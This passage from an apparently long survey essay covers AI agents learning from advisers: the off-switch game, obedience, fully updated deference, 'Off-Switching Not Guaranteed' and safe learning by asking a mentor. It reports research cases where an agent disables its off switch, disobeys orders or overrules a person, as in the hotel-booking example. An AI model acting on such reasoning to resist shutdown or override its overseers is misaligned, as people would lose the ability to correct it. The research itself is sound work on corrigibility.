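| Nearly sure of rain, but absent-minded | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Likes having a walking stick | 0 | 10 | −1 | 1 |

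An onlooker who wants to know whether it will rain sees someone carrying an umbrella, but that person's credence in rain could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Watching the same person on many similar mornings doesn't help, because all four explanations predict that they will carry an umbrella equally often.

The umbrella becomes good evidence once the onlooker knows the person's tastes. Suppose she loses 10 by getting wet and 5 by carrying the umbrella, has a $\lambda$ of 1, and has heard a forecast of either 90% or 10%. She takes the umbrella 98% of the time after the first forecast and 2% of the time after the second, so seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% forecast by about 55. If she took her umbrella every day, seeing it would leave the odds unchanged.

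The onlooker can learn her tastes by watching what she chooses as her beliefs vary in a known way. If she always believes the public forecast, and she takes the umbrella half the time when it gives a 50% chance of rain, then carrying it must be half as bad for her as getting wet. But the onlooker still can't separate how much she cares from how careful she is. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this model choices depend only on the product of $\lambda$ and the scale of the utilities, so someone who cares ten times as much and is a tenth as careful makes the same choices. The paper also acknowledges that people aren't really noisy choosers of this kind.

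In everyday life, people interpret one another fairly well. The forum post *Humans interpreting humans* suggests this is because people use much the same mental machinery to judge themselves and others, so they largely agree on what it means when somebody turns red and shouts. The post proposes treating these judgements as evidence about a person's preferences and rationality, but it presents this as an added assumption that behaviour alone can't justify. The assumption is weakest when the agent and the chooser are very different.

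### When to copy

An agent deciding whether to copy someone doesn't always need to distinguish that person's mistakes from their preferences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) prove in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that, with two options, an adviser who errs 20% of the time behaves just like one who never errs but wants the opposite thing 20% of the time.

Suppose the adviser picks its own better option 80% of the time. It shares the agent's tastes with probability $s$, and otherwise has the opposite tastes. Its choice is then better for the agent either if they share tastes and the adviser chooses well, or if their tastes are opposed and the adviser makes a mistake. The probability is

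$$0.8s+0.2(1-s)=0.2+0.6s.$$

The agent is right 55% of the time by itself. Copying does better if $s$ is above about 0.58, and doing the opposite does better if $s$ is below about 0.42. The agent should rely on itself if $s$ is between these values. The table gives both thresholds for advisers of different skill.

| How often the adviser picks its own better option | Do the opposite if $s$ is below | Copy if $s$ is above |
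|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

When $s$ is close to one half, the agent learns almost nothing from another's choices, even if the other chooses perfectly, because it can't guess whether their tastes match. It learns more from a stranger whose tastes are known to be the opposite of its own.

If the adviser's tastes are fixed, the agent can quickly learn which they are. Suppose $s$ starts at 0.5, the adviser errs 20% of the time, and the agent learns afterwards which option was better for itself. If the adviser picked that option, $s$ rises to 0.8, and copying the adviser's next choice is right 68% of the time. Otherwise, $s$ falls to 0.2, and doing the opposite is right equally often.

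The difference between mistakes and tastes matters again when circumstances change. Suppose an adviser's choices suit the agent 60% of the time. The adviser might share the agent's tastes and err 40% of the time, or it might err 20% of the time and share the agent's tastes two-thirds of the time. If the adviser then gets better information and stops making mistakes, copying it will always be right in the first case, but right only two-thirds of the time in the second.

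### Learning whom to copy

*Trust Issues* (Lee, Chirkov and colleagues, 2026) studies when to trust, ignore or invert what others do. One example is someone who enjoys bad films and so picks the one with the worst reviews. The study used simulations, with no human participants.

In each simulation, an agent and three peers search their own grids of 121 squares for high rewards. Neighbouring squares have similar rewards. The peers' rewards have correlations of about 0.6, 0 and −0.6 with the agent's, and the agent sees which squares the peers choose and what rewards they get. If a square gives the negatively correlated peer a reward one standard deviation above average, the agent should expect its own reward there to be about 0.6 standard deviations below average, so this peer is as informative as the positively correlated one.

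The learning model, SCALE, starts with every correlation set to zero. After each choice, it compares two estimates of the reward on each square a peer has visited, one from the agent's own results and one from the peer's. It gives more weight to squares where both estimates are fairly certain, then moves its estimate of the correlation 5% of the way towards the value this comparison gives. An older model treats a peer's results as a noisier version of the agent's own, so it can give those results less weight but can't reverse what they suggest.

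In 50,000 simulations of 30 choices each, an agent that knew the true correlations earned the most, and SCALE came second. The older model did only about as well as an agent that ignored everyone, even when it was told which peer to trust. An agent with the correlations reversed did worst. SCALE's average error in estimating the correlations fell from 0.4 to about 0.2. In another set of simulations, the agent met the same peers in five rounds with new rewards and carried over what it had learned about them. Its earnings rose from round to round, although the error levelled off at about 0.25.

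Laboratory studies often find that people make too little use of what others do. Lee and colleagues suggest that such caution may make sense for someone who doesn't know which people share their preferences. The copying thresholds support this, since an agent should ignore an adviser when $s$ is near one half, but the simulations can't show that people are cautious for this reason. The simulations also make the problem easier than it often is, because the agent sees what its peers earn and doesn't have to infer their tastes from choices alone, and because the peers never copy one another, which rules out cascades of copied choices.

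### Learning how rational an adviser is

Asmar and Kochenderfer take the opposite case, in which the adviser wants the same thing as the agent but may be bad at choosing. The adviser recommends actions, and the agent doesn't know the adviser's $\lambda$. It considers five possible values, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and has a credence for every combination of a value and a state of the world. When a recommendation $\sigma$ arrives, it updates them all together:

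$$\text{new credence in }(x,\lambda)\ \propto\ P(\sigma\mid x,\lambda)\times\text{old credence in }(x,\lambda)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, and the noisy-choice model gives the probability of the recommendation. Suppose the agent knows that three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, and starts with equal credence in each $\lambda$. If the adviser recommends the worst action, the agent's credence that the adviser is choosing at random rises from 20% to 76%. If the adviser recommends the best action, that credence falls only to 9%, since a random adviser recommends the best action a third of the time.

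An agent is usually unsure about both the state of the world and the adviser's reliability, so a surprising recommendation could mean that the adviser is bad or that the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent choosing between two roads gives north a 45% chance of being right, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be reliable (right 80% of the time) or guessing. If the adviser recommends north, the agent's probability for north rises to 60%, and its probability that the adviser is reliable falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. If the agent had given north only 5%, those probabilities would be 9% and 32%. An overconfident agent will therefore tend to blame a good adviser for its own mistakes.

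The method was tested in two standard planning problems. In one, *Tag*, the agent chases an opponent whose position is hidden. The table gives the average reward per chase when the agent gets a recommendation at every step. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Agent | Adviser with $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no recommendations | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Follows every recommendation | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
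| Assumes that $\lambda$ is 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Assumes that $\lambda$ is 1 | −8.0 | −5.7 | −3.9 |
| Learns $\lambda$ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

The agent that learns $\lambda$ does about as well as one that knows it. Following the worst adviser's recommendations does more harm than ignoring them, but the agent still gains by treating them as evidence. It also gains from an adviser that doesn't fit the model at all, a simulated sensor that gives a direction only when the opponent is near certain walls.

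If the adviser's quality changes, the agent does better when it assumes a small chance of change at every step. An agent that assumed a 5% chance recovered much faster after a good adviser turned bad. However, this assumption also makes the agent's estimates of $\lambda$ drift back towards complete uncertainty. In Tag, they had nearly reached it after about 33 steps, roughly the length of one chase.

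In another version, the agent gets a recommendation only if it asks. When the adviser in Tag chose at random, the learning agent asked an average of 0.33 times per chase and scored −11.3, close to the −10.8 it would have scored without advice. An agent that assumed a $\lambda$ of 5 asked about 22 times per chase and scored −15.0.

The learning agent was less successful in *RockSample*, where it collects rocks of unknown quality and loses 1 point for each question. It never asked anyone, even the best adviser, and so scored 10.2. An agent that assumed a $\lambda$ of 5 asked the same adviser 2.7 times per trial and scored 11.8. The learning agent's initial doubts presumably made the first question seem not worth the penalty, and it couldn't revise those doubts without asking. Its caution had some justification, since the agent that assumed a $\lambda$ of 5 scored only 3.2 with a random adviser.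 But an agent in this position can go indefinitely without learning how good an adviser is, and it may need a few questions without a penalty or some other record of the adviser to start learning.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also have to serve an adviser's goals without knowing exactly what they are. The adviser's choices are then evidence about those goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot (the agent) and a human (the adviser) who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

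Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the adviser. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. An adviser who never errs allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 5. If the adviser errs with probability $e$ either way, waiting is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot10(1-e)-\tfrac12\cdot8e=5-9e.$$

Waiting is better than acting as long as $e$ is below 4/9.

Wängberg and colleagues derive the general rule for any beliefs about the act and any error rates. It amounts to saying that the agent should wait rather than act if the harm it expects the adviser to prevent exceeds the benefit it expects the adviser to block. Here that means $4(1-e)>5e$. The adviser may allow harmful acts and block beneficial ones at different rates. Waiting is worth 1, the same as acting, if the adviser lets everything through, and 0 if it stops everything.

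The adviser's decision must depend on how good the act is. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch before a good act as before a bad one, the agent would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise for an agent whose beliefs about the act's utility follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the adviser allows an act of utility $U$, and $C$ the event that the adviser overrules what the agent would have done alone. Waiting is then better than the best alternative by

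$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the adviser responds to the act's utility. The second term is the utility the agent would lose if it were overruled at random. If the agent is certain what the act is worth, waiting for the adviser can do no better than acting alone, and does worse if the adviser might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms under several models of limited rationality that an agent with an imperfect adviser will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the act's utility.

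Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

An adviser may also make bad decisions because it knows less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that the agent's best policy is then sometimes to avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. A rational adviser will stop a good action if only the agent can see why it is good, and from the agent's point of view this is as bad as a mistake.

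### Obedience

Milli and colleagues study an agent that receives repeated orders from a person and can learn from all of them. They prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, an agent with a correct model does better by working out what the person wants from all the orders so far, and sometimes disobeying the latest one.

Suppose someone always prefers either coffee or tea, but asks for the wrong one 20% of the time. An agent that obeys every order brings the right drink 80% of the time. One that follows the majority of the last five orders is right 94% of the time, and it disobeys about 19% of orders. Milli and colleagues show that, in the long run, a learning agent follows only the orders that are best. The less rational the person, the more the agent eventually gains by learning, but the longer the learning takes.

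This depends on the agent considering the right possibilities. If the person wants tea on hot days and the agent doesn't account for temperature, it will treat a sensible order for tea as a mistake and bring coffee. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, agents whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than agents that obeyed blindly. Agents whose models included irrelevant things disobeyed too rarely, but still did better than the blindly obedient ones.

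The proposed solution is therefore a trial period. The agent obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only the first order in a task, would have chosen the same action. With the preferred method of estimation, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing something and the agent should go on obeying. In the simulations, this helped agents with incomplete models and did not harm the others. It is one of the few checks on an agent's model that don't require anyone to supply the right answer, although it relies on the early orders being mostly sensible.

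### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. The table continues the example in which the act is worth +10 or −8, with an adviser who errs 5% of the time.

| Credence that the act is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting wins if the adviser's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4.55 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.51 | 8.2% |
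| 99% | 9.82 | 9.40 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | never |

The problem of fully updated deference builds on this. It is an objection to keeping an AI system under control by making it uncertain about its own goal. Such a system would do even better by learning the goal from watching people, and it would then have no reason to let them shut it down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so people can correct its choice of colour but not its goal of making paperclips.

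In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, the adviser is the agent's only source of information about the goal. They concede that if there are other sources, the agent may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes the agent's willingness to defer depend on where else the agent can get information about the goal, as well as on its calibration and the adviser's rationality.

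The forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends the use of uncertainty about goals against this objection, while allowing that the approach may have other, unsolvable problems. If the agent has learned the goal correctly, there is indeed little wrong with its acting alone. A commenter argues that the hard part is still to design a learning procedure that ends up with the right goal, and that many researchers wanted an agent that accepts correction precisely because they doubt anyone can do this. On that point the objection seems right. Uncertainty makes an agent correctable while it is learning, but doesn't protect anyone once the agent is sure of the wrong goal.

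### Off-switching not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent may refuse to defer even before it has learned everything. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

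Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$. The value of asking becomes

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\cdot45-0.1\,\varepsilon\cdot5=40.5-41\varepsilon,$$

which is less than 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were less sure and thought the value was anywhere from −40 to 60, asking would be worth more than booking until $\varepsilon$ reached about 31%.

Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if he could still do as he liked. He loses by deferring because he gives up the option to overrule her. At $\varepsilon=2\%$ he would book even if she refused, because he would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her.

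Neth also doubts that agents will always want to learn. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead them. And exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of getting it wrong. An agent that distrusts its own predictions may also distrust what it will do with advice. If Alice's answers were perfect but Rob had a 2% chance of acting on the opposite of what she said, he would again do better to book without asking.

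Neth considers several replies. One is that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic, but a sufficiently confident agent will fail to defer at any error rate above zero. Another is that the agent is right not to defer to someone who may be mistaken. Neth accepts this if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to get everything right in advance, and initial beliefs about human preferences are presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. A third reply is that failures to defer may be very rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough that failures may not be rare.

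He has shown that there is no guarantee, but the hotel example exaggerates the practical problem in one way. At $\varepsilon=2\%$, Rob expects to lose only 0.32 out of 40 by asking. Serious harm occurs only if his confidence is misplaced. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that its act is worth +10 rather than −8, when such acts turn out well only 55% of the time. It can act now or wait for an adviser who errs 20% of the time. It expects 8.2 from acting and 7.04 from waiting, so it acts. At the true 55% rate, acting is worth 1.9 and waiting 3.68. An agent that corrected its confidence to match its record would have waited, even with no special inclination to defer.

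*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to value deference for its own sake. It adds separate terms to the agent's utility, one for deference and another that is 1 while the off switch works and 0 when it doesn't. In the example with the 5% error rate, a bonus of just over 0.42 for waiting would make the agent that is 99% sure wait. However, a bonus of 0.6 would also make an agent with even odds wait for an adviser who tosses a coin, because waiting would then be worth 1.1 and acting 1. The agent would defer regardless of whether the guidance was good. The paper also lists three conditions from work by Carey and Everitt: the agent shuts down when told to, the human tells it to whenever shutting down is better given what the human knows, and shutting down at the start does no harm on average. An adviser who tosses a coin doesn't meet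 the second condition.

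## Asking for help where mistakes cannot be undone

In the off-switch game, an agent that is confident enough acts alone, however much harm a mistake would do. On another view, the agent should ask for help when it is somewhere unfamiliar and a mistake could be irreversible, even if it usually predicts better than its adviser. Suppose the agent correctly predicts which road is open on 90% of days and the adviser on 80%, but today the agent is driving a heavy lorry for the first time, and the southern road crosses an old bridge. Its record in a car is little help in judging whether the bridge will hold a lorry, and if the bridge collapses, the agent will have no chance to apply what it learned.

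The adviser here is a mentor, who answers by showing what they would do in the agent's place.

### Why trial and error fails

Weighting advisers by average loss allows for occasional mistakes. Hedge's guarantee permits 19 extra errors in 1,000 days, so it offers no protection if the first error is fatal.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that must choose action *a* or action *b* in every round. In one environment, *a* gives a reward of 1 each time, while *b* leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by risking the trap, so every learning rule does badly in at least one of the two.

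Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Another approach compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so the agent is not penalized for having entered a trap. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed this way eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) similarly proves that agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment end up either destroyed or unable to reach any state in which they could be destroyed, because they must try everything infinitely often. Being unable to reach any such state would be a huge loss of capacity.

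*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) shows the effect in a small simulation where an agent had to learn to steer past an expanding hazard without ever being reset. At two settings, the hazard absorbed the agent at rates of 63% and 85%. A safeguard that took reversibility into account cut these rates to 0% and 21%, while a filter that favoured task-relevant exploration only cut them to 47% and 71%.

Even tiny risks add up if the agent takes them often enough. The table gives the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over a given number of steps.

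| Chance of safety per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent runs the same risk of an irreversible mistake at every step, it will almost certainly make one eventually, however small the risk. A record without such mistakes is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

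### A model with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this compounding into their measure of success. At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose action it then follows. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in state $x$, the agent's *regret* over $T$ steps is

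$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the mentor would have had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04.

As the horizon $T$ gets longer, the agent's total expected regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help should both approach zero. The regret goal is much stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which only requires the average regret per step to approach zero. To meet it, an agent with a longer horizon has to be more careful from the start, but this doesn't mean that an agent gets safer as it goes along.

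The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To apply them elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which is that what the mentor does in one state is almost as safe in a similar state:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

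The right-hand side is the distance between the two states multiplied by a constant $L$.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, states are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the highest risk in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong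 in about half of those, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if that class is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. One measure of a class's simplicity is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Policies of the form "cross the bridge if the load is below $c$ tonnes" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them crosses with the heavier of two loads but not with the lighter. The impossibility proof, by contrast, requires a class that allows every pattern across thousands of sections.

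A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are random enough that no narrow range of them is too likely. If an opponent can choose each state exactly, the result instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. The bridge policies don't meet this condition, because the opponent can always pick a load between the heaviest one known to be safe and the lightest one known to be unsafe.

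### Acting in familiar states and asking in unfamiliar ones

The algorithm runs a version of Hedge in which the "experts" are policies the mentor might be following. At each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the state. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks up the action that policy recommends.
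3. Among the states for which it has stored the mentor's answer, it finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose that same action. If even this state is further away than a set distance, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the state and the answer.
4. If the state is close enough, it takes the recommended action without asking.

In step 3, the agent compares its current state only with states in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Suppose the mentor crossed a bridge with a 5-tonne load and went around it with a 20-tonne load. An agent considering crossing with 18 tonnes compares its load only with the 5 tonnes. Although 18 tonnes is close to 20, the agent hasn't seen the mentor cross with a similar load, so it asks for help.

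Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the regret from each departure. Suppose the chance of safety changes by at most 0.01 per tonne, the agent asks for help unless a stored load is within 0.1 tonnes of the current one, and it departs from the mentor's policy 20 times. Each departure adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the total regret is at most 0.02. The algorithm uses a shorter distance for longer horizons. The number of departures may still grow, but the regret from each one falls faster. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the bound on total regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

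The agent doesn't need to know $L$. It also never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

### Getting somewhere as well as staying safe

The only goal in this model is to avoid catastrophe, and the agent is compared with the mentor on the same states. If the agent turns onto a slow one-way road, the comparison covers only how safely the mentor would have driven on that road. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) adds rewards and lets each action affect which state comes next. Regret is then the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either "Heaven", which gives a reward of 1 per step, or "Hell", which gives 0.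 An agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor is in Heaven has a regret of $T-1$ over $T$ steps. It would have almost no regret if the two were compared on the same states, because every action in Hell is equally bad.

Surprisingly, the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns reward without any changes. Its guarantee covers every suitable payoff function, including those that define "safety" as moving to a chosen set of states, so the agent is unlikely to end up in very different states from the mentor. If the agent's total excess risk is at most $r$, its lost reward is at most $(T+1)r$. With $r=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, that is about 100 out of a possible 10,000. As the horizon grows, $r$ approaches zero, and so does the lost reward per step.

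The 2025 paper also shows that the agent can replace Hedge with any method that predicts the mentor's actions well when given feedback on every step. The agent then gives that method feedback only on randomly chosen steps. If the agent asks the mentor on a tenth of the steps, the bound on prediction errors becomes at most ten times as large. Adding the distance check produces a method that avoids catastrophe.

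### Other triggers for asking

Kosoy's agent uses a list of hypotheses and has no measure of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that plans for the worst case. The table compares the three approaches.

| | When the agent asks | What the guarantee compares it with | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | No similar state in which the mentor took the action | The mentor | A known, learnable class of policies; meaningful similarity |
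| Kosoy | Some live hypothesis says the mentor would never take the action | The best possible policy | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; a mentor who never enters a trap |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The truth is among the agent's hypotheses; very large computing power |

In Kosoy's example with two actions, the agent needs to ask the mentor only once. Each hypothesis covers both the environment and the mentor's behaviour, and in every hypothesis the mentor avoids traps. So if the mentor takes *a*, the agent can rule out the environment in which *a* is the trap.

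The mentor can be unskilled, as long as in every state they avoid traps and have at least a small chance of taking the action that is best in the long run. When no action leads to a trap, someone who chooses at random meets this requirement. The agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe, then works out for itself which of those earn the most reward, so it can do much better than the mentor. If the agent's effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, Kosoy's bound on how far it falls short of the best policy, as a share of the possible reward, becomes ten times smaller, while the bound on the number of questions grows only tenfold.

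The agent takes some risks, because it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If it starts with ten equally likely hypotheses and the threshold is 0.001, it has up to a 0.9% chance of discarding the true one and losing its protection.

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its hypotheses by credence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined credence exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the hypotheses it kept. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about a bridge, and the usual road has an expected reward of 0.7 under each.

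| Credence | Value of crossing the bridge |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0 (it collapses) |

The expected value of crossing is 0.87, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser would cross. An agent with $\beta=0.95$ has to consider all three hypotheses and takes the usual road, while one with $\beta=0.85$ ignores the third and crosses.

Such an agent would never learn that the bridge is safe if it relied only on its own actions. So it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to its credences. It asks the mentor for help when, if those hypotheses are true, the mentor would do better than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin. If the agent is sure that the mentor would cross and the margin can be anywhere from 0 to 2, it asks 12% of the time. If the mentor crosses safely, the agent can rule out the third hypothesis, and it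 crosses by itself from then on.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent has a hypothesis that matches the real world until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero. No observation before the event can favour the truth over this hypothesis. As long as the agent still considers the hypothesis, any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

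This works even if nobody can describe the event in advance, provided that the agent's hypotheses are rich enough to include one that detects it. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w},$$

where $w$ is the agent's initial credence in the disaster hypothesis. With $w=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9999$, this is 99%. If $w$ were one in a million, the same guarantee would require $\beta$ to be within one part in 100 million of 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act first for a while, so that the agent starts with much more credence in the truth and in its disastrous variants. They also show that the agent doesn't just imitate its mentor. If heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5, and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

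### The quality of the mentor

An agent with no regret is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.999 chance of safety per step, both have a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the use if no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. This is reasonable, but the agent then needs to know the mentor's rate of rare disasters, and an ordinary track record may be far too short to reveal it.

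A mentor may also be safe only in the states they would normally enter. A careful driver who never takes an overloaded lorry onto a bridge may not know what to do if the lorry is already there and the bridge is cracking. Cohen and Hutter also worry that mentors who watch and step in when needed may not recognise the actions that lead to a complicated failure, even if they would reliably avoid that failure themselves.

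Kosoy's assumption excludes such mentors by requiring the mentor to avoid traps in every state, which is a demanding standard for a person. The other reply is that an agent that acts much like its mentor should rarely reach states the mentor would avoid. Cohen and Hutter prove a version of this: a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never takes an action its mentor would never take, provided the agent's hypotheses can detect such actions. The 2025 paper's separate comparison also supports this reply, because it penalises an agent for reaching bad states that its mentor would have avoided. But neither result offers much help to an agent that starts out on the cracking bridge, where it can expect to do only about as well as a mentor who doesn't know how to handle the situation.

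### What counts as familiar

Local generalization depends on how one measures similarity. A bridge at 1°C and the same bridge at −1°C are close in temperature, but the bridge may be icy only at −1°C. If the agent has seen the mentor cross at 1°C and treats the two cases as alike, it won't ask for help at −1°C. The 2025 paper discusses a similar case from medicine, in which the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of two spots on either side of that threshold would place them far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can tell how far a state is from the nearest relevant one it has seen.

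Recognising that a situation is new may well be easier than predicting what will happen in it. But Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent does this perfectly, and they concede that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. An agent with poor judgement about roads may also misjudge which roads are alike. They can't drop the assumption, because an agent with no way to generalise would have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is impossible even for some simple classes of policies.

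The number of questions is also a practical problem. In the 2025 bound, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which gives the following figures if we ignore constants.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
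| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

This is because the agent has to cover the whole range of states with the mentor's answers, and that range grows exponentially with $n$. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of earlier examples, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. They would also like agents to learn from non-catastrophic harm, as a person might learn from serious but non-fatal food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this.

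All these guarantees also require the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers. Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to be in the class the agent knows. Kosoy requires the agent's finite list to include the true environment together with the mentor's true behaviour. Cohen and Hutter require the least, because their agent can consider every computable environment, but exact calculation is then impossible in practice. Infra-Bayesianism also has agents plan for the worst case, but it is meant for agents that can't fully describe the true environment.

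## Trust where the adviser cannot be modelled

To apply Bayes' theorem to an adviser's statement, the agent has to judge how likely the adviser was to make it. A small child can't do this when a parent warns about electricity, because the child has no concept of most of what the parent knows. In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that every realistic agent is in the same position with some parts of the world. In his view, trust in an adviser the agent can't model has to be something other than a probability estimate.

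### Hypotheses with holes

An ideal Bayesian has a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility. Ngo calls this the third-person perspective, because the agent looks at the world as if from outside. He contrasts it with the first-person perspective of a baby or a single cell, which has only a few rough, overlapping concepts for making sense of a stream of sensations. He thinks people are closer to the cell than to the ideal Bayesian. Greater intelligence might not change this if the agents around them become more intelligent too.

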